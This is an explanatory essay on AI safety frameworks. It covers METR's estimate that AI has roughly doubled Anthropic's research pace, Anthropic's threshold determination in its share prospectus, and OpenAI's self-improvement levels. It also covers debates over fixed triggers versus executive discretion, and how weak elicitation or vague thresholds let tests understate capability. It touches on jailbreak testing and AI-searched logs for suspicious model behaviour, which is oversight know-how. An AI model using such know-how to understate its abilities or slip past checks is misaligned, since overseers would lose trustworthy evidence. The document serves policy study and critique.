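A simple economic model shows why the answer is so uncertain. In this model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to a power that represents how much coding contributes to research. With eight times as much code, output is multiplied by 2.8 if the power is one half, doubles if it is one third, and rises by only 23 percent if it is one tenth. Nobody has measured the power for Anthropic, and it may change as coding gets cheaper and other work becomes the bottleneck.

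Even a reliable figure for researchers' output would not establish how much faster AI models are improving. Researchers who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run, and many of the extra experiments will fail. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls of Anthropic employees on Slack, the workplace chat service, in October 2026. Employees answered with emoji reactions, reporting on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

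### Measuring the trend

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. They studied records of unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

METR could not have relied on its own tests, because only five of the 228 tasks in its suite took a person 16 hours or more. The Decoder reported this when Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of what the suite could measure. METR instead used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the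 main results.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

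The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Brinsa reports that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers is also hard to interpret. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

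On these figures, a technical choice about task difficulty could determine whether a rule that triggered at exactly double was met. METR also noted that Anthropic's progress before late 2025, the comparison period, may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. To avoid this, Anthropic's policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, so a ratio of 2 in METR's analysis does not necessarily meet the policy's definition.

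METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but called this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help it would have risen to only about 1.2 times the earlier pace.

Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could publicly disclose the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as forecasts for future models, but not their contents.

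### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Three months before the assessment came out, Anthropic had judged that it was just below the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, in its August 2026 Risk Report, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the speed. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. But the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reported that the company was now less confident in that rating, partly because its best task-based tests were saturated.

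The private version of the report was less reassuring. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and argued that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two".

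The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With an estimate that close to the threshold, the chance of being over it is not far from even. Under the cost rule, a developer that considered a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm would have responded once that chance reached 10 percent. Anthropic had no automatic trigger here, but it reported the result as if a central estimate below 2 had settled the question.

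METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside its assessment on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. But METR thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

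### The determination in the prospectus

Anthropic changed its conclusion on 10 November 2026 in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. According to Zinner, who compared the three versions of the prospectus, the amendment says that Anthropic determined it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It explicitly says that the determination does not rest on what the company has observed from current models.

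On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it reported that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

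Zinner reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and said that the model did not seem close to replacing all the company's researchers. This does not contradict the statement above, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects. Anthropic can expect the model's successors, together with everything else the company is doing, to double the pace even if the model itself falls short of the threshold.

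Reaching the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy lists work that it plans to do at this level:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
- logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and improper training
- systematic assessments of its models' behaviour, including by studying their internal workings
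- internal testing that finds ways round its safeguards better than the participants in its reward programme do
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had already met the testing goal in October. Its recommendations for the whole industry, which do not bind it, go much further. They include security that would probably stop well-resourced attackers and controls that even its own chief executive could not bypass.

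The determination may not trigger even the policy's firmest existing duty. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. But the November determination concerned future models and the company's overall pace, and Anthropic had just said that Mythos 5.2 did not qualify. On a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but has no model to which the duty applies. This gap may make little practical difference, because the list of plans promises outside review at the threshold and METR has already reviewed parts of two reports.

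The policy requires Anthropic to delay if it has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model and is clearly ahead of its rivals, so a forecast could help trigger the delay. But Anthropic could hardly show that it was clearly ahead while OpenAI was releasing models such as Astra.

Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and implications, and that more reports would follow. Its next regular Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. On 30 November, 20 days after the determination, Anthropic announced a pause in general releases, but the policy does not require a pause at this threshold. If the determination contributed to the pause, it did so through the judgment of Anthropic's leaders.

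### OpenAI's fivefold rule

OpenAI's framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model is High if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. It is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist (a leading indicator, in OpenAI's terms) or if it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this for several months (a lagging indicator). OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and says the time for one might fall to four weeks.

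*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that nobody could tell when a model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI does not define a generation, explain how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent, or say how many months count as "several". It also gives no test for a superhuman research scientist. The post adds that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology and hacking but none for self-improvement.

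One objection to the lagging indicator is that years' worth of progress would happen before its condition was met. If "several months" means six, then progress at five times the 2024 pace would add up to two and a half years' worth at the 2024 pace, and the post's estimate is about three. The condition also requires that the acceleration has already happened, while Anthropic can act on one that it expects.

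The post is less convincing when it suggests that a fivefold acceleration might be lost in measurement error. It cites an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ends of that range differ by a factor of about three, so a lasting fivefold change should eventually be detectable. The more serious difficulties are that detection could take many months and that much recent progress has come from later stages of training, which researchers measure less precisely.

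The two companies' numbers also lead to very different responses: a halt at OpenAI, and security projects, monitoring and reports at Anthropic. Because a halt is more disruptive, OpenAI is justified in waiting for stronger evidence, but not in setting a condition so vague that it could dispute whether the condition was met however strong the evidence was.

### Does an outcome avoid the elicitation problem?

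Measuring the rate of progress seems to avoid the hardest part of capability testing. Evaluators don't have to work out how to get the most research help from an AI system, because hundreds of employees are already trying to do that. If a new scaffold would make the system more helpful, the company's progress will not reflect that help until someone builds the scaffold.

But Anthropic and METR measured progress with benchmark scores, and those scores still depend on elicitation. A constant elicitation gap would lower every score equally and leave the slope unchanged, but a changing gap would distort the slope. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year on some index, and better testing methods also shrink the gap by 3 points in one year. The index rises by 13 points that year, so progress appears to have accelerated by 30 percent, even though the extra 3 points came only from better testing.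 Saturation can make progress appear slower, because models already near the top of a benchmark have little room to show further gains.

Judging by the rate of progress also causes delay. One strong model could be a one-off jump, so analysts need several models to establish that progress has sped up, and by then the research that produced them is over. Outside checks take even longer. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, its models would have improved in that time as much as they previously would have in seven or eight months.

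Working out the cause is harder still. When the trend rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly". In August it remained fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. By October METR put AI's share at about 80 percent. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had reached no consensus.

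Nobody can rerun the year without AI to find out who is right. Anthropic could randomly deny AI to some of its research teams and compare their results with the others', but this could slow the company down while it is racing competitors, and the comparison would miss any benefit that spreads between teams.

Anthropic's policy addresses both difficulties by requiring less proof. The company need not wait for a doubling it expects, or show that AI caused the change if that is plausible. These provisions serve partly as a safety margin, and they let Anthropic act in November while the evidence about current models was still ambiguous. They also leave outsiders with almost nothing to check. As Zinner points out, Anthropic does not specify in the prospectus which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so no later measurement could show that the forecast was wrong.

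## What do fixed triggers and discretion each do to the people who decide?

There is a similar choice in law between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a judge gives a standard its content afterwards. A fixed trigger is therefore a rule, and a threshold that executives interpret for each new model is a standard.

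### Are threshold decisions frequent and foreseeable?

Rules usually take more work to write than standards, because someone has to work out the answer in advance, but less work to apply, because no one has to work it out again in every case. If a rule takes W more hours to write and saves A hours each time someone applies it, it saves time overall after W/A uses. Rules therefore suit situations that are frequent and foreseeable.

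Suppose a developer's staff need 40 weeks longer to design a trigger than to describe a threshold in words, and the trigger then saves them four weeks of argument per model. They recover the extra time after ten models, but never recover it if models saturate the test after six.

Developers have announced only a few times that a model reached a threshold, but they have to check every significant new model against several thresholds, so the decision comes up much more often than the announcements suggest. Developers could also share a trigger, which would divide the work of designing it. Both points weaken the objection that these decisions are too rare to justify a fixed trigger.

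Foreseeability is the bigger problem. Anthropic stopped using its 2023 autonomy threshold as an automatic trigger after about 13 months, and it has had to revise even thresholds defined in words. It changed the one for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

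Fixed triggers, however, can make it easier to prepare. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to follow the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. Safeguards can take months to build, so a security team needs to know what it must have ready well before anyone has tested the finished model. If executives settle on an interpretation only in the week of the launch, the team won't have time to build what it requires.

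Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex law, since a rule can be detailed and a standard can be crude. Much of the case against score triggers compares one quiz score with a careful review of all the evidence, which mixes up the two choices. Some of the quiz's faults come from its simplicity, and a more elaborate rule might not have them.

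The legal comparison fails in one important respect, because a court applies a standard to somebody else's conduct, whereas an AI developer writes the standard, builds the model and decides whether the model meets it. Kaplow's analysis also assumes that everyone knows what compliance costs, but only the developer really knows what a delay would cost, and it has an obvious reason to exaggerate the figure.

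### Who decides, and who can object

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and what to do about it. The officer also interprets the policy and approves relevant decisions about development and release. The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree.

The decision-makers normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after deciding. Both bodies must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. Otherwise the policy gives neither body a veto, although a board can always instruct or replace a chief executive. Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers.

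At OpenAI the leadership can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and under the 2023 framework the board could overrule the leadership.

Most other companies' arrangements are harder to work out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria and found it generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic documented a position resembling a dedicated risk executive. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on their wider safety practices, also found decision-making authority unclear at Meta.

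Employees who disagree with a decision have some protection at Anthropic. They can report suspected violations of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, one of the recipients must be a board member. The company promises to investigate, to protect people from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

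But employees can report a violation only if someone has broken a requirement. In 2023, an employee who saw training continue after a model passed three of the five autonomy tasks could have reported a violation. Under version 3.4, an employee who thinks AI progress has sped up by a factor of 2.1, when the executives think it is 1.9, only disagrees with them. Anthropic collects such disagreements as internal feedback, which goes to the two executives with the draft report. The yearly outside review of compliance would not resolve them, because it covers procedure and not the substance of decisions.

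### What staff and outsiders gain from a fixed condition

The simplest argument for a fixed trigger is that the people who apply it have interests of their own. When Anthropic dropped its preset tests in 2024, a commenter on the forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* objected that employees would now design the tests as they went along and send the evidence to a chief executive who was "hugely incentivized to decide to deploy models".

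Executives' incentives can delay a response even when the executives are honest. Under the cost rule, a developer that counts a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm should respond once the chance of danger reaches 10 percent. But the company bears nearly all the loss from a false alarm (F), while the public would bear most of the harm from a miss (M). Suppose the executives give full weight to F and only a tenth of the proper weight to M. They will then respond only once the chance of danger reaches F/(F + 0.1M), or about 53 percent. They could read every test result correctly and still wait until danger was more likely than not.

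The one-tenth figure is invented. Executives who care about the public, or who fear being blamed for a catastrophe, would give M more weight. A board or a government could avoid guessing that weight by fixing the trigger in advance, based on the public's losses rather than the company's. This would also settle how much doubt is too much, which version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy left to its executives.

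A numerical condition also gives outsiders something to check. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, exceeded the numerical thresholds for hacking tests in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework that August no longer included them. xAI had not formally adopted the thresholds, and they did not restrain it. But outsiders could see that a model had exceeded them and that xAI had then removed them, which nobody could have shown if the draft had referred only to "substantial" hacking ability.

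A quantitative threshold is a trigger only if exceeding it leads to a specified response. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute still credited xAI's framework with quantitative thresholds, but found that it did not specify how exceeding one would lead to safeguards.

### How a requirement helped Anthropic's safety staff

Holden Karnofsky, a critic of rigid rules, provides the best first-hand evidence that a fixed requirement helps safety staff. He wrote the if-then primer, joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. He believes the old policy led the company to make its models much harder to *jailbreak* (trick into ignoring their safeguards) on biological and chemical weapons than it otherwise would have.

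The work depended on people all over the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who should get exemptions, and make sure partner companies offering the models used the same protections. Many of these people were busy with other work, and some had their own ideas about what was dangerous. Because the policy had made ASL-3 protection a public goal with the leadership's backing, safety staff could ask for help without having to argue for the protections from scratch each time.

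The requirement remained useful after Anthropic had met it. The company had published a report explaining why its safeguards were adequate. When somebody proposed changing a classifier or granting an exemption, colleagues would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. This made people consider changes more carefully without forbidding any.

Karnofsky is less sure that all this effort went to the right things. He thinks the policy led Anthropic to concentrate its security work on preventing the theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

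His account concerns a required safeguard, not a test score. Staff had influence because their colleagues knew what the company had promised and expected the next model to need it. Describing the safeguards precisely might therefore help staff more than setting a precise cut-off, provided everyone expects a model to reach the threshold.

### Karnofsky's case against severe consequences

Karnofsky objects mainly to what happened when the same approach reached the next level, where the old policy implied protecting models against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought it reasonably likely that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models tightly enough to have a similar effect.

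Declaring a threshold crossed could therefore have greatly damaged the company. Karnofsky also expected the public to gain little from it, because the evidence would probably be too ambiguous to persuade governments or rivals. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the capability, or that the safeguards were on course to be good enough. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. GovAI gives the same reasoning in its analysis of the rewrite and calls the result a perverse incentive.

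He also objects that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but ignore its purpose. Anthropic had already seen something like this when its three-month testing deadline led teams to prioritize frequent tests over good ones.

A company can also change the wording. Some employees believed that the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to stop even its own technically sophisticated staff from stealing a model. Karnofsky thought this was unrealistic in the time available. The text explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard, Anthropic changed the text to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that large-scale misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could carry out such a theft.

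That reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic adopted it only when the standard was about to take effect, and an outsider can't easily tell a sensible correction from a convenient one. A fixed requirement restrains a company only as much as the procedure for amending it does. Anthropic's procedure does make changes somewhat difficult. The board must approve them after consulting the Trust, and Karnofsky spent about a year pushing for the 2026 rewrite.

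### Is the trigger at fault, or the consequence?

Karnofsky's experience is weaker evidence against score triggers than it looks. Anthropic had dropped its preset tests in October 2024, before he joined full time. The thresholds that caused him so much concern were verbal descriptions, and executives judged whether a model met them. He describes the effect of attaching a severe consequence to a discretionary judgment, and the pressure could affect that judgment because people could argue about it.

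A score trigger would have left less room for argument at that step, but the pressure would have moved elsewhere.

| Arrangement | How a developer could avoid an unwelcome response | Who could notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A published score sets off a fixed response | Put little effort into elicitation, or change the rule | Mostly insiders for weak elicitation; anyone for a changed rule |
| Executives judge the threshold, and a fixed response follows | Treat unclear evidence as reassuring | Employees and reviewers who see all the evidence |
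| Executives judge the threshold and choose the response | Admit that the model has reached it, and do little | Anyone, but with no agreed response to compare it with |

Weak elicitation is the most worrying of these because it can happen without anyone making a decision they would have to defend. A team with two weeks left before a launch can just not try another scaffold, whereas someone who wants to interpret a result favourably has to write down an argument that colleagues can attack.

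A severe consequence does not always distort the finding. OpenAI declared Astra Critical even though its framework called for a halt at that level, and then did not keep to the halt. Like a distorted finding, this avoided most of the disruption, but it left the public better informed about the model.

Anthropic took the consequence out of the policy instead. Whether this makes executives more willing to act depends on how much protection is lost. If a milder response costs the company a tenth as much and prevents a tenth as much harm, F and M shrink by the same proportion, and the executives in the earlier example would still wait for a 53 percent chance of danger. If it prevents half as much harm for a tenth of the cost, they would act at 18 percent. Karnofsky wants safety policies to achieve the greatest reduction in risk for a given amount of commercial pain, which means raising the ratio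 of harm prevented to cost.

### Has the softer policy made Anthropic more candid?

Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest in its Risk Reports once they no longer carried such drastic consequences for the company. The threshold for automated AI research is an early, imperfect test of that expectation, because reaching it does not require a halt.

In August 2026 Anthropic still said the acceleration was below a factor of two, in wording that METR thought understated it. By then Anthropic no longer had fear of a halt as a reason to lean towards "no", but it may have had other reasons, such as its reputation, or may have believed that the true figure was lower.

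The November determination fits Karnofsky's prediction better. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Nine days later it launched a share offering that raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Executives would probably have found it much harder to say the threshold had been met if saying so had committed them to stopping work.

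However, investors can sue a company that leaves important facts out of a prospectus, so securities law may have had as much to do with the disclosure as the softer policy did. That would help explain why Zinner found the determination in the prospectus but no separate announcement on Anthropic's website.

Version 3.4 also keeps a few firm duties that each give executives a reason to avoid a particular finding. Concluding that a model is "highly capable" can lead to an outside review or a delay, and relying on the dangers of rivals' models brings in the board and the Trust. GovAI noticed a similar problem with the old policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was reaching the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. To use the clause, the company would have had an incentive to argue that its own models added little risk.

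Discretion can also produce more caution than a policy requires. Karnofsky doubted that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this one. Nine months later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco), though no threshold required it to. Amodei (2026) announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Nobody outside the company can tell what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

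### Do public goals work without a threat?

Karnofsky thinks the old policy's influence came mostly from everyone knowing the company had declared a goal, not from the threat of a halt. The Frontier Safety Roadmap relies on this idea. Its goals are supposed to be ambitious but achievable, and staff who miss one face embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews.

The first results are encouraging but limited. When Anthropic set its goal of becoming better at finding jailbreaks than the participants in its reward programme, it had only "moderate confidence" of success, and it finished almost three months early. But the company chose the goal and judged the result. A goal that staff already want to meet is also an easy test of a policy meant to influence people with other priorities. A goal that conflicts with a launch date would be a more informative test.

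Experience under the old policy can't settle the question either, because both influences were present at once. The colleagues who helped with the classifiers knew about the public goal and also knew that the next model might not be released without ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky therefore can't show from his experience of working under that policy what would have happened without the threat.

There is very little first-hand evidence about this. Karnofsky's is only one account, and he designed the replacement. No safety employee at OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable account of trying to use a threshold to hold back a model. People who lost such an argument may be the least free to describe it, since the evidence would usually be confidential.

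Critics outside Anthropic have focused more on trust. thezvi points out that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the commitments he now regards as mistaken, although he had helped design and promote the general approach. Employees and outsiders who had relied on the old commitments had no formal say in whether the company kept them.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

SaferAI, the nonprofit where Stelling and colleagues did their grading, criticised Anthropic's first rewrite in 2024. It objected that the company had replaced precisely defined thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions and was in effect asking the public to trust it. The later grading of all twelve frameworks suggests that vagueness is common across the industry.

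| Framework | Overall score | Score for governance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion combined | 51% | 75% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere for each criterion. The governance figure is high because companies can copy established methods from other industries, such as audits and independent risk officers, without waiting for better tests. The imaginary company would score only 28 percent for analysing and evaluating risk.

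Eight of the twelve frameworks scored 10 percent or less for quantitative capability thresholds. No framework scored more than 10 percent for measurable standards for misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks. Four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, scored 50 percent for a clear commitment to halt development if safeguards fell short, and most of the others scored 25 percent or less. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" where a firm commitment would matter most.

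These grades do not show that vague frameworks lead to worse decisions. Stelling and colleagues deliberately gave lower marks to discretionary language, so a flexible framework was bound to score badly. They also graded companies' written commitments rather than their conduct. They note that xAI promised to share its test results and then released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them. A company could also earn marks for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. In addition, SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

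Broader assessments have rated Anthropic more favorably since it loosened its policy. In July 2026, five months after the rewrite, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) again gave it the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency and its comparatively well-established framework. OpenAI led on risk assessment, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Ranking first in this group is a modest achievement, and the index covers much more than thresholds.

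GovAI's researchers initially disliked the rewrite but changed their minds as they studied it. Their main objection was that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. That commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. They did not expect anything like the same reaction if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable danger in a Risk Report while defending the release.

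But they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and the escape clause had always made the promise conditional. They came to think the new reports, which also cover some models used only internally, partly made up for the loss. They still worried that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They suggested some commitments that would burden Anthropic little and would not depend on rivals, such as requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

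Amodei says Anthropic has since begun hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and he wants the law to require other developers to do the same. Evaluators inside the company could notice weak elicitation, or a reading of the evidence that suits the company, while there was still time to object. They would have more influence if the company had also agreed in advance how it would respond when their objections were correct.

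The law may be pushing companies towards vaguer promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what counts as a violation. Prosecuting a company would be fairly easy if it published a numerical trigger and ignored it, but much harder if it had promised only to "consider" a pause, so company lawyers have good reason to prefer the second wording.

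## What would a better fixed trigger look like?

A better trigger would still turn a result into a response automatically, but it would account for the result's known faults. Researchers and developers have proposed many ways to do this. Some change how a test score counts, others measure something other than ability, and a few take the decision away from the company. Most address only one or two kinds of error.

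### Early-warning scores

Google DeepMind's framework defines *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company sets alert thresholds on its tests below those levels. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with hacking, but not the critical level, so the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. In April 2026 it added *Tracked Capability Levels*, which *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, later updated) describes as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

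An alert like this guards against misses caused by weak elicitation or slow preparation. It fails if it is set too close to the dangerous level, and nobody has a good way to choose the gap. The EU's code of practice requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. But the code doesn't specify the size of the margin, so a company could try to comply with 2 points or with 20.

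A fixed margin also gives less warning when progress speeds up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) studied OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin of 0.02 would have given a developer 11 months' warning at the old pace and about seven weeks' at the new one. A developer that needs six months to build safeguards should therefore define its margin in months and recalculate the trigger score whenever the pace changes.

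In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Holden Karnofsky discussed "tripwire capabilities", meaning abilities serious enough to require safeguards. He suggested pairing each one with the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and act on, and using tests that are easier to run to decide when the hard one is worthwhile. This would improve validity, but the hardest tests are also the slowest, as the large laboratory trial in biology showed.

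### Alarms without an all-clear

Weak elicitation makes scores too low, so a rule can require safeguards after a high score without treating a low score as a sign of safety. In the earlier example, the score of 73 would have triggered the safeguards, but the 64 would not have allowed the developer to go ahead, so testers would have gained nothing by stopping early.

It is hard to decide what would count as reassurance. Painter (2025) distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and establishing what it can't in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. To establish a limit, testers have to set harder and harder tasks until the model fails some. Painter, METR's policy director, thought this was already becoming difficult in early 2025. METR had spent months designing research tasks that would take an expert eight hours, and models did about as well on them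 as people did in their first two hours.

If no evaluation result can clear a model, the developer has to apply the safeguards to every model it makes, including those plainly too weak to be dangerous. A trigger that can only raise concern therefore needs some other way to exempt models.

### A duty to prove safety

A fixed trigger could allow the developer to rebut it. A score of 70 would switch on the safeguards, which would stay on until the developer showed that the model was harmless. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic had to make such a case for models notably more capable than earlier ones, even if no score had triggered the requirement. Google DeepMind requires a *safety case*, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level, before it releases a model that has reached a relevant critical level. In 2025 it extended this requirement to large internal uses of models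 that could greatly speed up AI research.

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes requiring safety cases at several stages of development and making the safeguards depend on how much confidence each case deserves. This would reduce false alarms, because a developer could avoid stricter safeguards by showing that a model is harmless, but the burden of proof would stay on the developer.

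*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes two main objections to safety-case-based pacing. First, companies that stop only when they fail to make a safety case may stop too late, and a company with poor security can leak dangerous methods without ever deploying a dangerous model. Second, nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve, and companies could continue as before with the reviewers' approval.

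The objection about timing matters less for a trigger that only turns on filters and security than for one meant to control the pace of the whole industry. The objection about judgment applies to both. The trigger turns the safeguards on without anyone's discretion, but people still have to decide whether to remove them. Discretion does less damage at that stage because the safeguards stay in place while people argue.

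### Minimum effort

OpenAI has argued that the harness, meaning the software and set-up around a model, can change important aspects of measured performance, and that evaluation reports should describe it. A trigger could go further and set minimum requirements for a valid test, such as a version of the model that does not refuse the tasks, ten attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt. A developer could then no longer get a low score by using only the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows for its long-term comparisons.

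But testers may do only the minimum, and any fixed number goes out of date. A rule written in early 2025 might reasonably have capped the budget at a few million tokens, because larger budgets did not help much then.

A stopping rule would last longer. It could, for instance, require testers to keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than two points. In AISI's hypothetical example, each doubling adds about 5.4 points, so testers would have to keep going. The test would then include how scores rise with budget, which outsiders could check from the records.

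### Several tests at once

Using several tests makes a trigger less dependent on the flaws of any one test. Suppose a developer has three tests, each of which misses 20 percent of dangerous models and flags 20 percent of harmless ones. If the tests' errors are independent, the trigger's error rates depend on how the developer combines the test results.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models flagged |
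| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one test is enough | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Two of the three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.8% |

The choice would have mattered for Claude Opus 4, which reached some of Anthropic's biology marks and not others.

The errors are rarely independent, because one team usually runs all the tests with the same scaffold and budget. If there is a 10 percent chance that poor elicitation causes all three tests to miss a dangerous model, the "any one" rule still misses about 10.7 percent of dangerous models (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.008). Adding a fourth test run by the same team would hardly help, but having a second team run the tests might.

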